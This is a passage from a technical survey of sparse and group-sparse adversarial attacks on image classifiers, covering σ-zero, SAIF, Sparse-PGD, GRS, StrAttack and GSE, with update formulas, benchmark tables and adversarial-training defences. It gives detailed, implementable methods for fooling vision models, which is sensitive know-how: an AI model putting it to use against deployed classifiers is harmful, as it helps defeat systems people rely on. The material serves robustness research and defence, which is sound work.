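Sparse-PGD needs a budget in advance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead look for the smallest number of changes that works. They replace the count with the smooth function

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.01 adds 0.09 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 1 adds 0.999. Increasing a change beyond about 0.1 adds very little more, so this penalty permits saturated values just as an exact count does.

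On its own, the smooth penalty leaves tiny changes all over the image, so σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero at each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model misclassifies the image and falls otherwise. As a result, the perturbed image moves back and forth across the decision boundary as the number of nonzero changes shrinks.

Cinà and colleagues count changed colour values rather than changed pixels. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the median number of changed values was between 11 and 32 out of 3,072. The median was 5 on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 and 3 on an adversarially trained ImageNet model. Adversarially trained models usually misclassify more clean images, and these images need no changes, which lowers the median. The lower figure therefore does not show that adversarial training made the second ImageNet model weaker.

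SAIF also separates a mask from magnitudes, but limits both the number of changed values and the size of each change. At each iteration, it uses the Frank–Wolfe method to find the best mask and magnitudes for the current gradient. The mask selects the k values with the most useful gradients, and the magnitudes are ±ε everywhere. Like Auto-Frank-Wolfe, SAIF then moves only part of the way towards these. The result is an average of permitted arrays, so no projection is necessary. However, averaging can leave the mask with more than k fractional entries, because the constraint limits only the sum of the entries.

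Comparisons between these attacks depend on the models and on the unit in which changes are counted. SAIF did far better than SparseFool and GreedyFool in Imtiaz and colleagues' tests on ordinary models. But Zhong and Liu found that, when attacks could change up to 20 pixels, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model withstood SAIF on 40.4% of images and projected Sparse-PGD on only 9.0%.

With 1,000 steps and budgets counted in colour values, σ-zero beat or matched the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of Cinà and colleagues' 18 settings. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which counts pixels instead, reports the reverse on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, where 19% to 37% of images withstood σ-zero but only 6% to 15% withstood the better Sparse-PGD variant. The choice of unit probably explains part of the difference. σ-zero counts a change to all three channels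 of one pixel as three changes, so its objective doesn't favour making full use of each pixel.

### Success rates at fixed pixel budgets

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also gives the most recent comparison, from November 2026, and introduces an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS is motivated by a limitation of gradients, which predict the effect of small changes. Recolouring a whole pixel is a larger change, and the error in the prediction can be as large as the effect itself. On the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and the actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04.

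Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even one that makes the attack worse. GRS uses the gradient only to propose swaps, and keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. To propose one, it favours new pixels with a high predicted gain, sets each to the corner colour given by the gradient's signs, and drops pixels that seem to contribute little. When GRS had to accept every proposal, the share of images that withstood the attack rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

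The table gives robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Each row covers one model at one budget, and each attack ran for 10,000 iterations.

| Model | Pixels | Sparse-PGD (better variant) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
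| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

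Ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 pixels are 0.1% of an ImageNet image. Training against dense perturbations gives limited protection against sparse attacks. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model in the table correctly classified 45.2% of images when an earlier version of GRS could change 5 pixels, 22.5% when it could change 10, and 0.4% when it could change 30.

These results also support the description of the perturbations as saturated dots. Replacing the gradient-chosen corner with a random one weakened the early version of GRS by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Using a quarter of its steps to further adjust the colours brought no significant gain, so once a pixel is at a corner, the steps are better used to find other pixels.

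### Training against few-pixel attacks

Zhong and Liu attacked each training batch with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD, using a larger budget in training than in testing. Plain adversarial training with these attacks (sAT) gave 84.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 36.2% when sparse-AutoAttack could change up to 20 pixels. sTRADES, which balances the loss on clean images against a penalty for changing the prediction under attack, gave 89.8% and 61.7%. An ordinarily trained network had 93.9% and 0.0%. On 100 ImageNet classes, sAT had 61.2% accuracy when the attack could change up to 200 pixels, and the ordinary model again had 0.0%.

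A model's measured robustness depends on which attack was used to train it and which is used to test it. Models that Zhong and Liu trained with PGD0 kept 56% to 61% accuracy when PGD0 attacked them, but only 2.4% to 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack. Sparse-PGD similarly misses weaknesses in models trained on its own perturbations. For the sTRADES model, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports 80.5% accuracy under the better Sparse-PGD variant, 61.4% under random search and 58.0% under GRS. This model's gradients tend to rank pixels in the wrong order, so a gradient-based attack alone greatly overestimates its robustness.

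Training with twenty attack steps per batch takes a lot of computation, but training with a single step gives much weaker protection. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that cutting the steps from twenty to one lowered accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES, and to zero for sAT. One of their one-step sAT models classified 77.5% of clean images correctly but 90.4% of images carrying the one-step perturbation, so it seems to have learned to use the perturbation to identify the correct class. The one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels rather than the wrong magnitudes, since scaling its perturbations down did not expose the weakness either, and they lay far from the ones sparse-AutoAttack found.

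Their remedy adds random noise to the training inputs, includes clean images in the loss, and uses soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes. With these changes, one-step training took 50 minutes and reached 63.0% robust accuracy at 20 pixels. The best 20-step version took five hours and 22 minutes and reached 65.5%, with 82.2% accuracy on clean images. The robust accuracies were measured with sparse-AutoAttack, so GRS might lower them by a few points, as it did for sTRADES.

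### Fewer pixels or smaller changes

An attacker who wants fainter dots can add an ℓ∞ limit, but must then change more pixels. In the eight-value example, lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the number of values the attack must change from three to six. This number can grow faster than the limit shrinks, because each additional value has a smaller gradient than those already changed.

Imtiaz and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet with untargeted SAIF attacks. The table gives the smallest number of colour values they tested at which every attack succeeded.

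| Largest change allowed | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 255/255 (no limit) | 100 | 50 |
| 100/255 | 200 | 100 |
| 10/255 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

For Inception-v3, the number of altered values rises thirtyfold as the limit on the change to each value falls by a factor of 25. Their product, the largest total change the attack could make, stays between 78 and 118 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attack therefore seems to need a roughly constant total change, whether concentrated in a few values or spread over many. This is approximate because the tested counts are far apart. Even at a limit of 10/255, the attack alters only 1.1% of the values, compared with about 98% for a standard dense attack.

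Zhu and colleagues' proximal step shows how the limit acts inside an algorithm. They penalise the count and cap each change at ε. Without the cap, a value survives if the gradient step moves it by more than √(2t), as in ordinary hard thresholding. With a cap below that cut-off, it survives only if the step moves it by more than

t/ε + ε/2.

For t = 0.02, the cut-off is 0.2 without a cap and 0.425 with a cap of 0.05. The cap leaves the penalty for changing a value the same but limits what the change can achieve, so fewer values pass the cut-off at a given penalty weight. To succeed, the attacker has to lower the weight, which lets more values pass.

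Their homotopy attack starts near the weight at which the image would stay unchanged, then lowers the weight in stages. Each stage starts from the previous perturbation and can change only a limited number of additional values. In targeted attacks with similar peak changes, it altered on average 43% fewer values on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet than earlier methods, and every attack succeeded.

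In Imtiaz and colleagues' tests, the method took about 1,500 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 15 for SAIF. They also report that it never succeeded on ResNet-50, even when changing 5,000 values, although it reached 100% success on Inception-v3 with 1,000. The failure on ResNet-50 looks more like a problem with settings or code than a limit of the method.

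## The group lasso attack on fixed blocks of pixels

Attacks that limit only the number of changed pixels tend to scatter their changes. StrAttack, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2018, divides the image into square blocks and penalises the size of the change in each block, which leaves most blocks untouched. It added this grouping to an optimisation method that Zhao, Liu and two colleagues had applied to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018). All four researchers were among StrAttack's nine authors.

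### The sliding mask and the objective

StrAttack defines its groups by sliding a mask of r by r pixels across the image, S pixels at a time. All the colour values under the mask at one position form one group, so an image of width W and height H has

((W − r)/S + 1) · ((H − r)/S + 1)

groups. If the stride S equals r, the groups tile the image without overlapping. If S is smaller than r, neighbouring groups share pixels. On a 4-by-4 array, for example, a 2-by-2 mask gives four separate groups at a stride of 2 and nine overlapping ones at a stride of 1. A stride larger than r would leave gaps between the groups, which Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, consider unsuitable for a structured attack.

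Xu and colleagues mostly used groups that did not overlap. For CIFAR-10 they chose 2-by-2 blocks, giving 256 groups of 12 values. For ImageNet, with images of 299 by 299 pixels, they chose 13-by-13 blocks, giving 529 groups of 507 values. For MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, they used 196 groups of four pixels.

The attack minimises

f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂,

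subject to two limits: every value of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1, and no value of δ may exceed ε in magnitude. The first term is the Carlini–Wagner loss, multiplied by a constant c. The second is the usual squared ℓ2 distortion, and the third is the group lasso penalty. Without the third term and the limit ε, this is the Carlini–Wagner attack. Xu and colleagues suggest γ = 1 and τ = 2.

At a stationary point of this objective, ignoring values that have reached a limit, a block stays unchanged exactly when the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient over that block is at most τ. In a changed block, this norm equals τ plus 2γ times the ℓ2 norm of the block's change. The penalty therefore restricts the attack to blocks whose gradient norm exceeds τ, and blocks with larger gradient norms receive larger changes.

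### How the alternating direction method solves it

Standard optimisers have trouble with this objective. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses Adam, which follows gradients, but the group term has no gradient where a whole group is zero. Alternating gradient and proximal steps, as described earlier, handles the group term alone, but here a single proximal step would have to handle the group term and the limits together. Shrinking groups and clipping values one after the other does not in general solve the joint problem, because clipping a value changes its group's ℓ2 norm and therefore how much the group should shrink.

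The alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, avoids the joint step by giving each part of the objective its own copy of the perturbation. It applies the loss to a copy z, the distortion term to δ, the limits to w and the group penalty to y, then gradually forces the copies to agree. Three arrays of multipliers, u, s and v, accumulate the differences between z and the other copies, and a constant ρ sets how strongly these differences are penalised.

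Each iteration first updates three of the copies, for which exact formulas exist:

| Copy | Part of the objective | Update |
|---|---|---|
| δ | squared ℓ2 size | ρ/(ρ + 2γ) · (z − u/ρ) |
| w | limits on each value | z − s/ρ, clipped to the permitted range |
| y | group lasso | max(1 − τ/(ρ‖q_G‖₂), 0) · q_G for each group, with q = z − v/ρ |

The updates for δ and y are the plain rescaling and the group threshold described earlier, here with a cut-off of τ/ρ.

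The loss of a neural network allows no such formula. The algorithm therefore replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the current z, and adds a term (η/2)‖z_new − z‖₂² that discourages large moves. The best new z is then

z ← ( ηz + ρ(δ + w + y) + u + s + v − ∇f(x + z) ) / (η + 3ρ).

This is a weighted average of the old z and the three corrected copies, minus a small fraction of the gradient. In the paper, ρ is 1 and η starts at 5, so the first iteration subtracts an eighth of the gradient. Because η grows with the square root of the iteration number, the fraction falls to about 1/161 by iteration 1,000.

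Each iteration ends by updating the multipliers: u ← u + ρ(δ − z), and likewise for s with w and v with y. The cut-off τ/ρ is 2 at the paper's settings, while the finished CIFAR-10 perturbations have an average ℓ2 size of only 0.35 over the whole image. A block can still pass the cut-off because the updates to v accumulate. While a block of y is zero, every iteration subtracts ρz from v in that block, so the quantity compared with the cut-off keeps growing. If the loss held z at a size of 0.1 in one block, always in the same direction, the block would pass the cut-off after about 20 iterations. Where the loss pushes only weakly, the other copies pull z back to zero before that happens.

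Of the four copies, only y has whole groups at exactly zero. The *StrAttack* code from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) therefore tests y on the network after every iteration and keeps the successful version with the smallest ℓ2 norm. It also searches over c, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. Since c multiplies the gradient, this search affects how many blocks pass the threshold.

An attacker still cannot specify the number of blocks. Zhu and colleagues object that reaching the desired sparsity with a fixed penalty weight takes trial and error, and that StrAttack converges slowly and sometimes unstably, especially when it enforces high sparsity. By default, the released code runs StrAttack for 27,000 main iterations per batch of images, with two gradient evaluations per iteration, whereas the same script gives the Carlini–Wagner attack at most 12,000 iterations with one evaluation each.

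### Overlapping groups and refinement

When groups overlap, a pixel in two groups may need to shrink by two different factors, so Xu and colleagues replace the single copy y with a separate copy of the entire perturbation for each group. They shrink each copy only inside its own group and leave its other values free. The z update then averages over all the copies.

For overlapping groups, Xu and colleagues use a 3-by-3 mask with a stride of 2, so most pixels belong to one or two groups and some to four. The mask fits in 15 positions in each direction on a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack needs 225 copies of all 3,072 values. Because the z update averages over so many copies, its first step subtracts 1/232 of the gradient instead of 1/8. They acknowledge the large storage requirement, and it may be why they report no overlapping results for ImageNet. Copying only the 27 values in each group would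 serve the same purpose with less than 1% of the storage.

The group threshold also weakens the groups it keeps, and the second extension deals with this. After the main procedure, StrAttack sets the smallest 3% of the remaining changes to zero and fixes all the zeros. Taken literally, the paper's formula would also delete every negative change, because it zeroes everything at or below the cut-off, but the code compares absolute values. StrAttack then minimises the loss and the squared ℓ2 size over the other values, within the same limits but without the group penalty. This refinement succeeded for 73% of the perturbations. It could be applied to any attack once the set of changed pixels is fixed.

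### Distortion compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeting each of the nine wrong classes once per image. The networks were small convolutional ones, with accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they attacked an Inception-v3 network using 100 images and nine random target classes per image. They also compared how well the perturbations transfer and how closely the changed blocks match the regions the networks are sensitive to.

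The table gives averages for a randomly chosen target class. Every attack in it succeeded on all images. Each colour channel of a pixel counts as a separate value, so the most values an attack can change in one image is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 268,203 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and attack | Changed values | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
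| MNIST, StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| MNIST, StrAttack with overlap | 157 | 16.2 | 1.95 | 0.508 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack with overlap | 562 | 7.1 | 0.328 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

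The CIFAR-10 results favour StrAttack most clearly. The attack changes 16% of the values (487) instead of 96%, and the ℓ2 size rises by less than 2%. If every value in a changed block moves, those 487 values fill about 41 of the 256 blocks. As in the linear example, fewer, larger changes can evidently replace many small ones with almost no increase in ℓ2 size.

On ImageNet, StrAttack again changes about a fifth as many values, but here the ℓ2 size rises by 56% and the largest change grows from about 8/255 to about 19/255. The pattern is similar for the easiest and hardest target classes, where the ℓ2 size rises by 53% and 58%. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues claim strong group sparsity at the same level of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortion as the best existing attacks. On ImageNet, the distortion claim holds only for the ℓ1 size, which falls. They say the ℓ2 size is larger because the Carlini–Wagner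 attack minimises it directly. But that attack does the same on CIFAR-10, so this does not explain why the penalty raises the ℓ2 size so much more on ImageNet.

The paper also states that StrAttack has the lower ℓ∞ size on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 figures contradict this. On MNIST the statement is correct for the average case, but this may be due to the limit ε rather than the group penalty. The released code sets ε to 0.5. For the hardest target class, StrAttack's largest change on MNIST averages exactly 0.5, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no such limit, averages 0.664.

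Small differences in ℓ2 size probably mean little. With overlapping groups, StrAttack's perturbations on CIFAR-10 are 5% smaller in ℓ2 size than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attack with extra penalties and limits should not be able to find smaller perturbations than one that minimises ℓ2 size alone, so the Carlini–Wagner attack had probably not reached its minimum. Xu and colleagues ran it for up to 1,000 iterations at each of nine values of c.

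Overlap makes the perturbations smaller in ℓ2 norm but less sparse. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower sparsity to pixels that belong to more than one group. However, the overlapping runs also use a larger mask, and the experiment does not separate the effect of mask size from that of overlap.

On ImageNet, the number of changed values also includes many changes that are too small to store. Saving the attacked image in steps of 1/255 would round away any change of less than half a step. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations have an average ℓ1 size of 198, so at most about 101,000 of their 263,140 changes can be half a step or more, and rounding would undo at least 162,000. It would also undo some of StrAttack's changes, which average about three quarters of a step. Xu and colleagues' code counts every change above one ten-millionth and does not round the images, so the fivefold difference may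 not hold for saved images.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the small changes matter to the Carlini–Wagner attack. When they kept only its largest changes, as many as StrAttack makes, just 6.7% of the attacked images still fooled the network, so the small changes are essential to that perturbation. The pixels with the largest changes may still have been a good choice. With κ at zero, the attack stops just past the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation is likely to restore the correct label. It would have been fairer to re-optimise the remaining changes, as StrAttack's refinement does.

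### A later test on other networks

Sadiku and colleagues later adapted StrAttack's code to a different software library and ran it with the recommended settings on three other networks. It again succeeded on every image. With random target classes, it changed an average of 231 pixels on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, 15,071 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 8,729 on an ImageNet vision transformer. In the original experiments, it changed about 162 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 17,400 on ImageNet, assuming all three channels of each affected pixel changed.

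The ℓ2 sizes are much further apart. Sadiku and colleagues measured 1.86 on CIFAR-10 and 3.97 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, about five and four times the original figures respectively. These results don't directly contradict the original ones, because the networks differ. But the effect of τ and γ depends on the size of a network's gradients, so weights chosen for one network may suit another badly. StrAttack's low distortion on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that the group penalty produces low distortion in general.

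Sadiku and colleagues also counted clusters of adjacent changed pixels and found an average of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 17 to 18 on ImageNet. The penalty favours changing whole blocks but does not encourage those blocks to be close together, so the changes still fall in many parts of the image.

### Results on defended models

Xu and colleagues tested StrAttack on an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They generated 5,000 untargeted examples with each of three attacks. For StrAttack they used the refined version with γ set to zero, which removed the penalty on ℓ2 size. The table gives each attack's success rate at four limits on the largest change to any pixel.

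| Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient-sign | 1% | 2% | 9% | 94% | 654 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 1% | 2% | 10% | 96% | 723 |
| StrAttack | 1% | 2% | 10% | 99% | 279 |

StrAttack changes 36% of the pixels, compared with 83% and 92% for the other two. Its success rate is nearly the same as theirs at every limit, and stays low until the limit exceeds the one used in training. Grouping the changes makes the perturbation sparser here but does not get around the defence. The paper gives only one count of changed values per attack and does not specify which limit it applies to.

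Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network, did not protect against StrAttack. The attack succeeded on all 9,000 examples for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every temperature T tested, where T controls the softening. Xu and colleagues explain that distillation makes the logits about T times larger without changing their relative values, which the attack depends on. The success therefore comes from the Carlini–Wagner loss, which had already defeated distillation, and provides little evidence about the group penalty.

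A simpler form of adversarial training adds a fixed set of attacked images to the training data. Xu and colleagues retrained one MNIST network with 9,000 Carlini–Wagner examples and another with 9,000 StrAttack examples. StrAttack still succeeded every time, but the average ℓ2 size of its perturbations rose from 2.16 on the original network to 2.58 on the first retrained network and 2.61 on the second. Training on structured perturbations gave almost no more protection against StrAttack than training on dense ones.

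## Counting groups and letting groups form

The group lasso shrinks the perturbation in every block it keeps, and StrAttack's blocks lie on a fixed grid regardless of the image's content. Later attacks avoid this shrinkage by counting the active groups instead of adding up their magnitudes. GSE also drops the fixed blocks and lets connected regions form during the attack, while ATOS gets a similar effect from heavily overlapping windows.

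### Counting active groups

Zhu and colleagues extended their homotopy attack to groups by penalising ‖δ‖₂,₀, the number of groups that contain any change. The image must be divided into groups before the attack starts. According to Sadiku and colleagues, these groups come from SLIC, which divides an image into superpixels, small regions of similar colour.

After a gradient step has produced v, the proximal step compares two options for each group. Setting the group to zero gives an objective of ½‖v_G‖₂². Keeping it gives t + ½‖Π(v_G) − v_G‖₂², where Π clips every value to its permitted range. The group therefore survives only if

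‖v_G‖₂² − ‖Π(v_G) − v_G‖₂² > 2t.

A surviving group keeps its clipped values in full. In the earlier example, v = (0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.05), with t = 0.04, groups 1 and 2 stay as they are and the other two become zero. If no value can exceed 0.15, the left-hand side falls from 0.100 to 0.078 for group 1 and from 0.103 to 0.090 for group 2, so only group 2 survives. The cap reduces group 1 more because most of its size comes from one large value. StrAttack needs separate copies of the perturbation to combine a group penalty with limits on each value, but here one formula handles both.

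Zhu and colleagues' targeted attacks all succeeded with an average peak change just under 0.05, and they changed an average of 5.5 of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of 423 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed 7% of the groups but 16% of the values (502 of 3,072), so the groups it chose must have been much larger than average. This happens because the count penalises large and small superpixels equally. Grouping also tripled the number of changed values, from 165 in the ungrouped version of the attack.

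### Choosing positions for a fixed shape

In Zhong and Liu's grouped version of Sparse-PGD, the attacker chooses a shape, such as a row, a 3-by-3 square or a letter, and the maximum number of copies. The attack keeps one score for each possible position of the shape, rather than one for each pixel, and selects the positions with the highest scores. A transposed convolution places a copy of the shape at each selected position. Clipping the result at 1 where copies overlap gives an ordinary pixel mask. To update a position's score, the attack sums the mask's gradient over the pixels that a copy at that position covers.

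When stamps overlap, fewer of them might cover the same pixels. Finding the smallest number is difficult in general, so Zhong and Liu count the stamps they use instead. In their simulations with fewer than five 3-by-3 squares on CIFAR-10, the smallest possible number averaged more than 95% of the number used.

The grouped attack also showed that the scattered attack had overestimated a model's robustness. Zhong and Liu's sTRADES model kept 61.7% accuracy when sparse-AutoAttack could change any 20 pixels, but only 46.7% when the grouped version could change two 3-by-3 squares. Two such squares contain at most 18 pixels, so the 20-pixel limit also allows every perturbation confined to them, and the search over free pixels must have missed many that work. Two squares can be placed on a CIFAR-10 image in only about 400,000 ways, far fewer than the ways to choose 20 pixels, and this probably makes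 good solutions easier to find. A model trained against the two-square attack kept 72.3% accuracy under it.

Fixing the shape can also make an attack much weaker if the changes must be small. When each value could change by at most 8/255, a letter A covering 1,747 pixels reduced an ordinary model's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes to 2.0%. An 18-by-18 circle pattern with 208 pixels reduced it only to 44.2%.

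### How GSE grows a region

GSE (Sadiku et al., ICLR 2025) does not fix a partition of the image, or the shape or number of groups, in advance. It runs for 200 iterations. The first 30 on CIFAR-10, or 50 on ImageNet, select which pixels to change, and the rest determine how much to change them.

Each pixel has its own penalty weight λᵢ, and all the weights start out equal. An iteration of the first phase has four steps:

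1. Take a gradient step on the attack loss plus a penalty on the perturbation's ℓ2 size.
2. Apply the ℓ1/2 proximal step with each pixel's own weight, then combine the result with the previous one to add momentum.
3. Make a mask that is 1 at every changed pixel and 0 elsewhere, and blur it with a Gaussian kernel. The blurred value Mᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is high where many nearby pixels have changed.
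4. Divide λᵢ by 1 + Mᵢ wherever Mᵢ is above zero. Everywhere else, divide it by a constant q, which is at most 1.

The cut-off of the ℓ1/2 step is proportional to λᵢ^(2/3), where λᵢ is the weight on pixel i. Inside a solid region of changes, Mᵢ is 1, so the weight halves at each iteration and the cut-off falls by 37%. Beyond the kernel's reach, the weight rises at a rate set by q. Sadiku and colleagues set q to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, which quadruples the weight at each iteration, and to 0.9 on ImageNet, which raises it by 11%.

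Take a strip of seven pixels with starting weights of 1, a blur kernel of (¼, ½, ¼) and q = 0.25. Suppose that only pixel 3 has changed after the first iteration, and pixels 2 to 4 after the second. The weights become:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After iteration 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| After iteration 2 | 3.20 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 3.20 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

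The cut-off is now 13 times as high at pixel 7 as at pixel 3, so a new change at pixel 7 is unlikely. The region can still grow outwards, but slowly. If the mask stayed the same, pixel 5 would need six more iterations before its weight fell below 1.

At the end of the first phase, GSE freezes the set of pixels whose weights are lower than at the start, which in the example are pixels 2 to 4. The set can include unchanged pixels that lie close to changed ones, so when an isolated pixel changes, its neighbours are usually included too.

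The second phase minimises the attack loss plus μ‖δ‖₂ over the frozen set and keeps all other pixels at their original values. It uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum from the previous iterate. The ℓ1/2 penalty tends to produce large changes, which can shrink and spread across the region once the penalty is removed. StrAttack's refinement follows the same principle but works on blocks the grid has already determined.

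Sadiku and colleagues prove that the descent in the second phase behaves exactly like unconstrained descent on a problem with fewer variables. The proof doesn't cover the choice of pixels, which they describe as a heuristic, so the frozen region may not be the smallest or best one. The attacker still influences the scale of the regions, because the width of the blur kernel limits how far a region can spread in one iteration.

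### Clusters, patches and changed pixels

Since GSE has no predefined groups to count, Sadiku and colleagues measure grouping in two other ways. For the cluster count, they link adjacent changed pixels and count the connected pieces. For the patch count, they count all the positions in the image where a square window would cover at least one changed pixel. With an 8-by-8 window and no changed pixels near the border, a single changed pixel gives a patch count of 64, a 5-by-5 block gives 144, and 25 pixels that are far apart give 1,600.

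A perturbation that covers the whole image forms one cluster, so a low cluster count does not always indicate sparsity. Neither count depends on how strong the changes are.

The table gives Sadiku and colleagues' ImageNet results. The third method, the nuclear-norm attack, favours low-rank patterns. All averages except the success rate include only successful attacks.

| Model, goal and attack | Success | Changed pixels | Clusters | Patches | ℓ2 |
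|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted, GSE | 100% | 1,629 | 8.4 | 3,428 | 1.50 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 | 15.3 | 11,693 | 2.31 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, nuclear-norm | 47.4% | 13,760 | 3.8 | 16,345 | 1.81 |
| ResNet-50, targeted, GSE | 100% | 12,014 | 14.6 | 16,724 | 2.93 |
| ResNet-50, targeted, StrAttack | 100% | 15,071 | 18.0 | 20,921 | 3.97 |
| ResNet-50, targeted, nuclear-norm | 7.3% | 19,356 | 7.6 | 26,591 | 3.17 |
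| Vision transformer, targeted, GSE | 100% | 2,667 | 7.7 | 4,571 | 2.87 |
| Vision transformer, targeted, StrAttack | 100% | 8,729 | 17.2 | 13,349 | 3.50 |
| Vision transformer, targeted, nuclear-norm | 11.2% | 6,002 | 9.7 | 7,427 | 3.51 |

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, GSE changes 78% fewer pixels than StrAttack, in about half as many clusters and with a smaller ℓ2 size. It changes 1,629 pixels, or 1.8% of a 299-by-299 image. Sadiku and colleagues report 0.5%, which doesn't match their own pixel count. The nuclear-norm attack makes fewer clusters, but they are very large.

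The patch counts add little information here because they mostly follow from the numbers of pixels and clusters. If each attack's changed pixels formed equal-sized square clusters, 8-by-8 windows would give patch counts of about 3,700, 12,700 and 17,100 for the three untargeted attacks, all within 9% of the reported figures.

GSE's advantage is much smaller in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where it changes only 20% fewer pixels than StrAttack. Harder targets may require changes across more of the image, which leaves less room to reduce the number of changed pixels. But GSE still changes 69% fewer pixels in targeted attacks on the vision transformer, so this explanation doesn't hold for every network.

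The abstract reports a 38.4% improvement in group sparsity for targeted attacks on ImageNet. This is the reduction in patches on the vision transformer, from 7,427 to 4,571, relative to a nuclear-norm attack that succeeded only 11.2% of the time. Compared with StrAttack, which always succeeded, the reduction is 66% on the same network and 20% on ResNet-50. The abstract's other figure, 50.9% on CIFAR-10, is relative to StrAttack.

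The experimental settings probably favoured GSE. Sadiku and colleagues tuned its parameters to minimise the number of changed pixels plus the number of clusters while keeping a 100% success rate. They left StrAttack at its recommended settings and ran it for only 200 iterations, far fewer than its released code uses by default. StrAttack may not have converged, which could help explain why its perturbations had large ℓ2 norms in their tests.

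GSE has a smaller lead over other attacks that do not use a convex penalty. In targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, it changed an average of 107 pixels, compared with 113 for the grouped homotopy attack and 109 for SAPF, the perturbation-factorisation method. Its changes formed 2.6 clusters, compared with 4.3 for the homotopy attack and 4.9 for SAPF, but its perturbations had the largest ℓ2 size of the three. GSE took 4 seconds per image, while the homotopy attack took 754 and SAPF took 277. GSE's success rate was not perfect on every model, as its targeted attacks on a wider CIFAR-10 network succeeded 94.8% of the time.

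### Phase length, speed and an adversarially trained model

Sadiku and colleagues tested whether the first phase produces the grouping by varying its length. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, and every attack succeeded.

| First-phase iterations | Changed pixels | Clusters | Patches | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,260 | 16.3 | 3,529 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 1,437 | 10.5 | 3,442 | 1.41 |
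| 50 | 1,558 | 8.1 | 3,356 | 1.43 |
| 70 | 1,462 | 5.9 | 3,048 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1,433 | 4.4 | 2,656 | 1.44 |

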